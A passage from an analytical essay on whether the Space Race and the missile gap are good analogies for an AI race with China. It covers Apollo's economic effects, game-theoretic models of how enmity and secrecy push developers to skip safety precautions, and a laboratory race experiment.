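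Eisenhower refused to pay for a Moon landing, saying he would not "hock his jewels" for one. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 by claiming that American prestige was declining. In April 1961, three months after he took office, the Soviet Union sent the first person into space, and an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy asked Johnson, now his vice-president, to find a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". On 25 May he asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade.

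Kennedy made the public case for the programme at Rice University in Houston in September 1962, when he said that his generation did not intend to "founder in the backwash" of the coming age of space. This is an early form of the claim that countries which fall behind in a technology will go under. Putin used much the same image in 2018, when he spoke of countries drowning in a technological wave. Kennedy was blunter in a private meeting in 1962 with the heads of NASA and the National Science Foundation, telling them "I am not that interested in space" and that the only justification for spending so much was to reach the Moon before the Russians. He had considered other ways to impress the world, such as medicine, foreign aid or desalinating seawater, but he doubted any was dramatic enough and did not expect Congress to pay for more medicine or aid.

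NASA's share of federal spending rose from about 0.9 per cent in 1961 to a peak of 4.4 per cent in 1966, according to *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023). Its annual budget grew from $744 million to $5.9 billion in those five years. By 1970, the year after the first Moon landing, its share had fallen to 1.9 per cent.

### A race for prestige

The Moon programme is hard to explain as a military project. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, advised that major achievements in space add to national prestige even when their scientific, commercial or military value is marginal. The Saturn rocket, which Eisenhower approved and which later carried astronauts to the Moon, was useless as a missile. Barnhart therefore describes the Space Race as a prestige race, in which states compete to look superior rather than to protect themselves, as they do in an ordinary arms race.

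A country has prestige in this sense when everyone thinks that everyone else thinks it has some admired quality. A secret weapon can make a country safer but can't give it prestige. To give prestige, an achievement has to be rare, conspicuous and understandable to people who are not experts. By 1960 the United States had launched more satellites than the Soviet Union, and more sophisticated ones, but it got little credit for them. When the head of NASA suggested that a broad range of achievements would make America pre-eminent, Kennedy mentioned a $125 million particle accelerator at Stanford. He said everybody told him it was the best in the world, and "I can't even think what it is".

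The theory also predicts when such races start. A leading country has the most to lose from change, so it waits. It joins in when a country just below it succeeds at something on which the leader's reputation depends. By then its standing is already in doubt, so it tends to spend too much. Sputnik fits this pattern well, because American leadership since 1945 had rested heavily on science and the Soviet economy seemed to be catching up. Foreign opinion shifted too, and in US Information Agency surveys in 1960, more than half of the Europeans questioned expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States in science within a decade. Eisenhower was right about the military balance, but he had underrated how the launch would look abroad. His opponents' talk of a race exaggerated the loss of standing, but some of that loss was real.

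Barnhart says much less about how prestige races end, but the logic implies that they end when one side achieves something impressive enough to settle who leads. Repeating the winner's feat would only make the loser look like a follower. A military race has no such stopping point, because each side's weapons remain dangerous to the other. Axios points out that after the Moon landing, both countries gave up on further human exploration of space for decades. NASA's budget fits the prediction only loosely. Its share of federal spending peaked three years before the landing, probably in part because much of the hardware had to be built before the missions could fly.

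Barnhart applied the idea to AI in 2022, when the American government was spending far less on AI than many experts thought it needed to. One possible reason, Barnhart argued, was that China had not yet done anything with AI as easy to grasp as a satellite. If this theory is right, American policy will react more to how visible China's progress is than to the progress itself. Many politicians thought the release of DeepSeek's reasoning model in January 2025 was a visible event of this kind.

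### The missile gap

The missile gap differed from the Space Race because it concerned weapons and because only the American side believed in it, while Soviet leaders knew they were behind. Many Americans thought that by about 1961 the Soviet Union would have several hundred ICBMs and the United States a few dozen, and that a surprise attack might then destroy most American bombers on the ground.

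The forecasts started high. In December 1957 the CIA (1957) estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in service about a year after the first ones were ready, and 500 within three years. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1958) gave the dates as 1960 for 100 missiles and 1961 or 1962 for 500. According to a footnote, analysts had chosen both numbers arbitrarily to give some measure of Soviet production capacity, not to estimate what the Soviet Union would probably build. That distinction mostly disappeared in public debate. The journalist Fred Kaplan noted at a forum published as the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that 500 had also been the forecast for Soviet bombers in 1961. When CIA economists showed that Soviet factories could not be making so many bombers, other analysts kept the figure of 500 and concluded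 that the Soviets must be making missiles.

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that the CIA had cut its forecast by early 1960 while Air Force forecasts stayed higher, and notes that the Air Force stood to gain larger budgets from a larger threat. Day's *Of myths and missiles* explains that the first successful mission of the Corona spy satellites, in August 1960, reduced the uncertainty, but that the satellites did not prove until late 1961 that no missiles were hidden in the unexplored parts of Siberia. The intelligence estimate of September 1961, included in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and thought there were about 50.

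| Forecast or count | Date it applies to | Soviet ICBMs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, late 1957 | 1960 | 500 | Arms Control Association |
| CIA estimate of capacity, August 1958 | 1960 | 100 | CIA |
| CIA estimate of capacity, August 1958 | 1961 or 1962 | 500 | CIA |
| CIA forecast, early 1960 | End of 1960 | 36 | Arms Control Association |
| CIA forecast, early 1960 | Mid-1961 | 100 | Arms Control Association |
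| Joint intelligence estimate, September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | State Department |
| Later historical count | End of 1960 | 2 | Arms Control Association |
| Later historical count | 1961 | 4 | JFK Library |

The United States was never behind. Its first ICBM, the Atlas, was ready in September 1959, and the first Soviet one went on duty in January 1960. Yet in October 1960, a few weeks before the election, Kennedy said on television that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s. Official estimates were still far too high, so he was not inventing the danger, but he preferred the Air Force's figures to the lower ones he heard from the administration. In a taped conversation as president, he joked about the missile gap and described himself as one of those who had "put that myth around". In the same conversation, McNamara blamed the myth on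 patriotic but emotional people in the Pentagon.

The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and he told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than Americans' belief in Soviet power. The historian Tim Naftali explained at the same forum that Soviet records opened since then show leaders who feared an American attack and bluffed to hide their weakness. Late in 1959, with American alarm near its height, Khrushchev decided that the armed forces were costing too much and more money should go to consumer goods. So a rival's boasts can help create a false race, but a government that hears them can't safely assume they are empty. Naftali asked how a president without good intelligence could call a bluff and survive politically.

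By Gresham's account, the United States went on to build roughly 1,000 of a new missile, the Minuteman, about a tenth of the 10,000 that military planners had discussed. That was still far more than the four missiles the Soviet Union had turned out to have. The false forecasts explain only part of the buildup, because the United States kept building after it learned they were wrong.

The Soviet force then grew quickly. By October 1963, American analysts expected it to have 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, according to an estimate published by the State Department. An earlier estimate, reproduced in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, had predicted that new, better-protected American missile sites would bring a "steep increase" in the number of ICBMs the Soviets needed. The evidence that a false race became a real one is weaker than this sequence suggests, because the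 analysts of September 1961 thought that Soviet leaders had wanted several hundred launchers all along, but had built few because the first model was too cumbersome and a better one was on its way. American missiles may have made the Soviet build-up larger or faster without causing it.

The strategist Wohlstetter (1974) disputed the usual lesson that Americans always exaggerate threats. After the missile gap, he wrote, they underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer than the roughly three years in which they had expected a gap. American spending on strategic forces also fell steeply from its high level of 1956 to 1961, though it would be expected to rise if each side's fear kept driving up the other's budget. The missile gap therefore shows that a race can be largely imaginary, but it doesn't show that the next race is likely to be imaginary too.

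### What the Moon money did for growth

People who call for a new "moonshot" often assume that the first one made the country richer. The economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley tested this. NASA gave contracts to places that were already good at relevant technology and might have grown anyway, so they identified which industries in which counties had the right skills before the race began. They did this by searching American patents from before 1958 for technologies described in declassified CIA reports on the Soviet programme. They used the Soviet programme so that NASA's own choices would not influence their definition of space technology. They then used data from 1947 to 1992 to compare the growth of those industries with that of others, before and after NASA's money arrived.

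The published version, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), reports only modest economic effects. In industries that benefited from NASA's money, measures such as employment and capital grew by 35 to 50 per cent, the two economists say in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). But other industries in the same county did not benefit, nor did neighbouring counties, and the companies did not become noticeably more productive. Each dollar NASA spent raised local output by about 30 cents. Ordinary government spending typically adds 60 to 80 cents, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches.

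Kantor's explanation is that the programme mostly sped up and combined existing ideas. The study may miss some benefits, since it covers manufacturing and the money paid to contractors, but not research at universities or NASA's own laboratories, or inventions that spread abroad. Even so, it weakens the argument that racing pays for itself. The two economists would judge a moonshot by how much people value the mission. AI might do better by the usual economic measures because it could be useful in almost every industry. Whalley notes that companies need time to learn how to use such technologies, so the gains may come late. But the effects of the Moon programme were not much bigger in the late 1980s and early 1990s than in the 1960s and 1970s.

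### How well the comparison with AI holds

The Space Race did not start with a finish line. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the first astronaut, and Kennedy then picked a goal distant enough for the United States to catch up. The lack of a finish line is nonetheless the usual objection to comparing AI with the Space Race, as the AI Action Plan did. *Beyond the Space Race*, by Scott, a former American diplomat who later worked on responsible AI at Microsoft, adds that people do not even agree on what AGI means, so it may arrive gradually without anyone being able to name the day. A government could still set a finish line for AI by announcing, say, a race to cure a disease. That would work for prestige, but it would not reassure anyone who fears that a rival's superintelligence could give that rival a decisive advantage.

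Private contractors did most of the work on the Moon programme, but taxpayers paid for it, so Congress could end it by cutting its funding. NASA's share of federal spending more than halved between 1966 and 1970. Private companies lead investment in American AI, and they will keep investing as long as they expect to make money, whatever politicians say about who has won. In 1961, politicians needed race rhetoric to persuade Congress to fund something that would not otherwise exist, whereas AI companies can now use it to ask for permits, contracts and lighter rules for something they are already building.

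Progress in AI is also harder to see. Anyone could tell whether a rocket had reached orbit or blown up on the launch pad, but people often disagree about which of two AI models is smarter, as Axios points out. On Barnhart's theory, this should make a prestige race over AI less likely, or push governments towards showy demonstrations. It also makes a mistake like the missile gap easier to make. Satellites could settle the argument over missiles because missiles needed large launch sites, but no photograph can show how capable a rival's unreleased AI system is.

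The comparison between the Space Race and AI is closer than the people who make it usually admit, because rockets and AI both have military uses. The Intercept complained in 2019 that politicians who invoke Sputnik leave out the nuclear missiles that the same rocketry made possible. Still, the United States could partly separate civilian rocketry from military rocketry. It had a civilian space agency, and its Moon rocket was no good as a weapon. Separating civilian from military uses is much harder with AI, since a model that is good at writing software may also be good at breaking into it.

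AI also has more competitors than the Space Race did. Two governments controlled nearly all spaceflight in the 1960s, so each knew which rival it had to beat and bargain with. Many companies and several governments are developing AI, and a country could beat one rival while falling behind another.

Some critics think the comparison does harm even where it is accurate. They object that it presents technology as a zero-sum game, puts pressure on governments to regulate less, and favours high technology over social problems. History best supports the objection about priorities, since Kennedy himself told his advisers that the Moon programme had "wrecked our budget and all these other domestic programs". The zero-sum objection is partly right. Only one country could be first on the Moon, but Sputnik gave the Americans a precedent for spy satellites, and many countries now use satellites that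 neither side could have kept to itself. The Space Race offers little support for the worry about regulation, because the main American response was to spend money and create a public agency. That worry comes from the AI debate itself. The Intercept reported that companies such as Facebook and Google were already citing Chinese competition as a reason not to regulate them.

Defenders of the comparison argue, with good reason, that the Space Race produced enormous public investment and no war. Barnhart suggests that prestige races may even be a fairly peaceful alternative to conflict, because countries can compete for standing without threatening each other's safety. The race did not prevent agreement either. The Outer Space Treaty, which bars countries from putting nuclear weapons in orbit, dates from 1967, two years before the Moon landing. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the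 AI company DeepMind, rejects talk of an AI arms race but recommends the Space Race as a model, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. She sees it as a case of diplomacy turning a dangerous rivalry into one with rules.

The reply works for the Moon programme, but Sputnik also set off the panic about missiles. Russell and Kennedy did not clearly distinguish falling behind in space from falling behind in weapons, and the same alarm helped win funding for both. Someone who invokes the Space Race today may hope to inspire another Apollo, but cannot control whether the audience, or the rival, takes it as a call for a space race or an arms race.

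## What formal models of races predict

After Sputnik, American politicians changed their minds about the Soviet lead, the danger and the importance of rockets all at once, so historians cannot easily tell which belief changed policy most. In a model, game theorists can change one belief at a time. They describe a race with a few numbers, assume that each competitor does the best it can given what the others are doing, and calculate how much risk each one takes.

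A leader's words could change those numbers in three ways. They can raise the perceived prize, as Putin's remark about the ruler of the world might. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) quote that remark to explain why they don't treat such a race as bargaining over how to divide a prize. Words can also make the rival seem closer, as Huang did when he put China "nanoseconds behind". Finally, they can raise enmity, which in these models means how much worse a competitor considers a rival's win than its own. Vance's picture of "enslaved" Americans expresses very high enmity in this sense.

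### Why enmity can make haste pay

In an invented example, two developers are racing to build a powerful AI. Each values its own safe win at 1, a safe win by its rival at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. A developer with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a safe win by the rival is as bad as a disaster.

When both developers are careful, each wins half the time, and the winner has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If only one skips tests, it wins 70 per cent of the time but has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster when it wins. Each developer values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. With a careful rival, a developer that is also careful has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95 × (1 − e), or 0.95 − 0.475e. If it skips tests, its expected value is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.95 × (1 − e), or 0.845 −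 0.285e.

With enmity at 0.3, care is worth 0.81 and haste 0.76, so the developer runs its tests. With enmity at 1, care is worth 0.475 and haste 0.56, so it skips them. The developer switches when enmity passes about 0.55. The technology and the odds are the same in both cases, and the developer skips tests only because it thinks worse of a world in which the rival has won. Skipping them raises the overall chance of disaster from 5 to 15.5 per cent. Rendall and colleagues fear that real officials could similarly come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

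The rival's choice matters too. Suppose that if both developers skip tests, each again wins half the time. At an enmity of 1, both will skip tests and end up with 0.4 each, although both would have had 0.475 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by skipping tests whatever the other does. At an enmity of 0.4, the best choice depends on what the developer expects its rival to do. If the rival is careful, being careful yields 0.76 and skipping tests yields 0.73. If the rival skips tests, being careful yields 0.62 and skipping them yields 0.64. So when both are careful, or both skip tests, neither gains by switching alone. In this middle range, a speech could start a race without making anyone more hostile, by convincing the rival that the speaker's side has stopped being careful.

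People who want the United States to race usually assume that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that they may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, each country benefits when the other holds back and is worse off if it provokes the other into racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, governments either pause or race, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how the damage from an uncontrolled superintelligence compares with the "winner's advantage", a number that includes hostility between the countries. A government that has convinced itself that losing means subjection will therefore find the moratorium much less attractive.

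### Racing to the precipice

Most later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which concerned a technology that did not yet exist. In the model, each team can choose any level of safety, instead of only care or haste.

Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. As in the invented example, a team gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

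The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters. Precautions lower a team's score by at most one point, so if capabilities range from 0 to 10, the most capable team will usually win whatever precautions it takes. If μ is close to 0, a team can get ahead only by taking fewer precautions, and every team abandons them completely.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The calculation is easiest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and are equally likely to win. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. This increase is multiplied by s × e to get the team's gain, because winning is better than losing to a rival by e, but only if the AI works, which has probability s. The team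 also raises the risk that its AI fails by ε in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. Teams cut safety until the gain equals this expected loss, at s = μ/(en), or choose complete safety if μ/(en) is above 1. Below complete safety, doubling either enmity, e, or the number of teams halves the safety level.

In a second version, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Weak teams then take the most risk, because they need to. In a third, everyone knows everything, and the leader chooses its safety level by looking over its shoulder. If its lead over the second team is Δ, it sets safety at Δ/e, or at complete safety if the lead is at least as large as e. Any less caution would be unnecessary, since at that level the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to cut corners to overtake. With μ set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

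| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

These percentages are so high because, with μ at 1, dropping all precautions is worth as much as the whole difference between the best possible team and the worst. They are not forecasts, and the useful results are the directions in which risk moves. Risk always falls as enmity falls, and it nearly always rises with the number of teams. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

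The leader's formula, Δ/e, shows how two common kinds of race talk reinforce each other. A leader with an advantage of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses complete safety. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50 per cent. If the leader also believes its advantage is only 0.25, the chance rises to 75 per cent. Speakers who warn that China is about to catch up usually add that its victory would be terrible, so an audience that believes them lowers its estimate of the advantage and raises its enmity.

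The model has no separate parameter for the size of the prize, because a safe win is always worth 1. A bigger prize increases the risk only if the loser is shut out of it. A cure for cancer that everyone could buy would not change enmity, but the power to dominate the world would raise it. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish two sources of enmity, dislike of the rival and the harm that losing would do. They presume that the United States would have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. But even bitter enemies are unlikely to cut many corners on safety for a slightly better fighter jet. A leader can thus raise enmity without criticizing China, by describing AI as decisive.

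### When information calms a race and when it inflames one

In the table, teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' are always the safest. This is surprising, since much of the fear in the missile gap came from ignorance. Knowing everyone's capability is sometimes safer than knowing only one's own and sometimes riskier. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, this knowledge lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent, but if μ is 2 and enmity is 1, it raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent.

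Emery-Xu and colleagues explain this by adding luck. In the older model the highest score always wins, but in theirs a small lead only improves a state's chances, by an amount that depends on a parameter they call decisiveness, m. A state with performance k wins with probability e^(mk) divided by the sum of e^(mk) for both states, where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. When m is 0, each state has an even chance. A lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time when m is 6 and more than 99 per cent when m is 50.

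Learning about a rival can then make a race safer or more dangerous. States may discover that they are far apart, so the one behind has little reason to take risks and the leader has little to fear. Or they may discover that they are closely matched and drop their precautions. In the main simulation, which sets enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When luck plays a large part, dropping precautions gains a state little, so even closely matched rivals have no good reason to do it.

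The history of the atomic bomb fits this account fairly well. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could accurately forecast the remaining work. Spending rose enormously, and the first test went ahead even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared it might ignite the atmosphere and urged a delay for more calculations. Beliefs about the rival's progress also mattered. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

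Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that hype about rapid and certain progress makes a race look more decisive, and so more dangerous, than it may be. Their example was press excitement about language models, which they contrasted with expert forecasts that human-level AI was decades away. That example now looks weak, but the reasoning applies to any leader who exaggerates how close the race is to its end.

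Emery-Xu and colleagues read Khrushchev's boasts about missiles as a failed attempt to use the calming effect. If Americans had believed they were hopelessly behind, they might have given up. But they could not check the claim, so they thought they were behind in a race they could still win, and built more missiles. The paper contrasts this with South Africa, which secretly assembled its first atomic bomb in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. In the model, "risk" means careless engineering, but the danger in the missile race was a huge arsenal. The paper also uses the Space Race as an example of a public success intensifying a race. That example depends on Sputnik having surprised American policymakers, but Eisenhower's officials had expected a Soviet satellite that year.

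Even a true claim of being far ahead does not always calm the other side. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research in which a wider gap lowers the risk between mild competitors but raises it between bitter ones, presumably because a desperate laggard has little to lose. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy technologies before they know how to make them safe, also finds that hostility matters. If the competitors are only moderately adversarial, or if the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

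In all the calculations so far, each side chooses once, but real developers can speed up, slow down and watch each other for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady pace that neither firm controls. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as the AI gets further ahead of safety research.

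The firms race if the danger is small, but if it is large, the leader holds back without any government forcing it to, until safety research or the other firm catches up. In between, either outcome is possible, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. Patience and faster safety research make restraint easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

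Openness helps in this model because restraint lasts only if each firm can see the other speeding up and respond. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before anyone reacts, which makes cheating more tempting. Information about rivals' progress therefore intensifies the final stage of a race between close, hostile rivals when a small lead decides the outcome. It eases a race when a weak competitor learns that it cannot catch up, or when rivals can keep checking on each other and have time to respond.

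Fudenberg and Koh's result also implies a fourth way that rhetoric can affect a race, by changing beliefs about the danger. When Trump likened warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, he was telling people that the risk of disaster is low, which is the condition under which firms race. Talk about AI's enormous power could have the opposite effect. A technology that can make one country ruler of the world also sounds like one that could go badly wrong, and in this model greater danger favours restraint. The net effect of such a speech depends on whether the audience remembers the power or the danger.

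### When rules help

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found that regulation helps only under some conditions, even if competition makes everyone careless. The paper simulates a population of developers who meet in pairs, race through a series of steps towards a large prize, and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Developers who ignore safety move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains.

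Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the prize is close. If everyone is unsafe, prizes arrive 1.5 times as often, so developers as a group gain more than if everyone were safe, as long as setbacks destroy less than a third of the gains. An individual developer has a much stronger reason to be unsafe. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Across the two kinds of rival, the unsafe developer wins three times as much, 1.5 times as fast. Safe development therefore spreads only if the chance of a setback is above about 78 per cent.

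When the risk of a setback is between 33 and 78 per cent, regulation helps, because carelessness spreads even though developers would be better off if all of them were careful. Above 78 per cent, developers are careful without regulation, and below 33 per cent, regulation only delays the benefits. This last finding is questionable because the calculation counts only developers' gains and losses. Han and colleagues report that the results hold when a setback also hits other developers, but they do not count harm to the public. A 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe for bystanders would be a good reason for rules, even if developers were doing well.

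The distance to the prize affects the outcome as much as the risk does. If the prize is far away, steady earnings along the way matter more than coming first. Developers then do well if they are always safe, or if they start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Han and colleagues also find conditions in which developers are more cautious than is good for them. In this model, a leader who convinces companies that the prize is near could therefore make them less careful without mentioning China.

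American AI companies also race each other, which the race frame leaves out by treating each country as a single runner. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, the more firms there are, the larger the share each puts into speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win, Wioletta Dziuda explained in a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work. This could explain why some company heads warn of disaster while building the technology as fast as they can.

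Giving every firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they can spend some of the extra on precautions, but past the critical size it makes AGI more dangerous. A government that responds to race talk by helping many companies at once to beat China may therefore mostly intensify the race at home. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes slow its rivals by committing to caution, if they believe the commitment. Industry-wide rules can also slow rivals, so a company that calls for regulation may want relief from competition as much as safety.

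*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to hurry into three parts: discounting, which means valuing benefits now above benefits later; an externality, because a developer does not bear all the harm of a disaster; and the contest with rivals. A developer with no competitors would still feel the first two. If leaders stopped talking about a race, they could weaken only the third.

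### Spirals and deterrence

Competitors in these models act on what they believe, so a false belief that a rival is close and dangerous affects their behaviour as much as a true one. The models make precise an argument by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), who assessed the risks of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race. They argued that the narrative can be dangerous even if nobody is racing, because people who believe in a race have reasons to cut corners on safety and governance and to expect conflict. They therefore also looked for other ways of describing the rush to build AI that would encourage countries to collaborate. A collection of essays from Cambridge (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) similarly holds that the race frame's accuracy matters less than its power to bring about the race it describes.

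The objection to this argument is that silence can also be dangerous. Political scientists had the same disagreement about the Cold War, and Robert Jervis set out the two sides in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In the spiral model, the security dilemma repeats until two states that mainly want to be safe are more frightened and better armed than either wanted. Firm talk makes this worse, and reassurance can stop it. The usual example is Europe before 1914. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes the first step of such a spiral over AI, when one side considers its hedging reasonable and the other sees it as aggression.

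In the deterrence model, one state really wants to expand and is watching for weakness. Conciliation encourages it to demand more, while firm talk backed by strength persuades it to stop. The usual example is the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s. Both models can be right about different rivals, and applying either to the wrong rival can be disastrous. Because both sides in a spiral also look aggressive to each other, governments can't easily tell which situation they are in.

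Formal models of races give some support to both reassurance and firm talk. A believable promise of caution can slow competitors down, which favours reassurance. But Fudenberg and Koh also show that the threat of a future race can keep both competitors restrained in the present, which is a form of deterrence. They mention proposals to go further and sustain restraint between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centres. Economists who study patent races have long known that a laggard can become discouraged and drop out, as defenders of firm talk would hope.

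But a deterrent threat has to be conditional, such as "We will race if you do," so that the rival has a reason to hold back. Most of American leaders' race rhetoric is closer to "Whoever wins AI wins," which implies that the speaker will race whatever the rival does. The deterrence model therefore supports this rhetoric less than it may seem to. The rhetoric could still discourage China from competing at all, but only if China's leaders believed both that they could not catch up and that they could live with losing.

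### Numbers that nobody has measured

Nobody knows the value of e, the level of enmity, for the American government or any AI company, or how much a president's speech changes it. Modellers choose such numbers themselves and work out the consequences. They can show that higher enmity would lead to less safety, but finding out whether leaders' words in fact raise enmity, or make the prize look larger or the rival closer, requires evidence about people.

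Even a speech that changes beliefs might not change behaviour. In the invented example, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.6 makes a developer with a careful rival abandon its tests, but raising it from 0.6 to 1 has no effect because the tests have already been abandoned. A survey could therefore show a sharp rise in hostility that changed no one's behaviour, or miss a small rise that led a developer to stop testing.

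The people whose beliefs affect the race may also not be the ones listening to leaders' rhetoric. Engineers and executives decide how much testing to do, and they can judge a competitor's products for themselves. Officials have intelligence reports, as Eisenhower did, although he still ended up spending money in response to other people's fears. A model with one decision-maker on each side cannot represent a president who doubts the race but must answer to a Congress that believes in it.

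Experiments can supply some of the missing evidence about behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports that players in a laboratory race tended to take more risks when they fell behind. However, these players could see the score and did not have to rely on a politician to know who was ahead.

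## What people do in laboratory races

Experimenters can put people in a small race for real money and see how much risk they take. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported the experiment closest to the models of AI races. They turned Han's earlier model, in which developers choose between speed and safety, into an online game and recruited players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

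### A race for a two-pound prize

Each player took the role of a company and competed against one other player. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and after every later round, so the players didn't know which round would be last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

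Choosing Unsafe risked a setback, which wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. Only winners and tied players faced this risk. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

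The formulas that Fernández Domingos and Han give make it possible to work out what a player could expect to earn, in units, by making the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 109.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 12.2 |

With a maximum risk of 10 per cent, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does. With the higher maximums, two Safe players earn far more than two Unsafe ones, but a player who expects an Unsafe rival still does better by choosing Unsafe. Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe choices within a race. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race, that single choice carries a risk of only 10 per cent, even when the maximum is 90.

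Players received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn up to £5 more. Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished, and most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main regressions cover 338 people and 2,888 decisions, all from the second round onwards. The players' average age was 28.5, half of them were women, and 44 per cent were South African.

### Players copied their rivals

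Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, and these predictions failed. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. They also expected players' general attitude to risk to affect how they played. To measure it, they had each player pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. These picks did not predict what players did in the race.

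The group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, significantly more than the other two groups (one figure caption in the paper has the difference the wrong way round). But this group was added later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a maximum of 60 per cent. In regressions that account for nationality and other characteristics, the three groups did not differ significantly.

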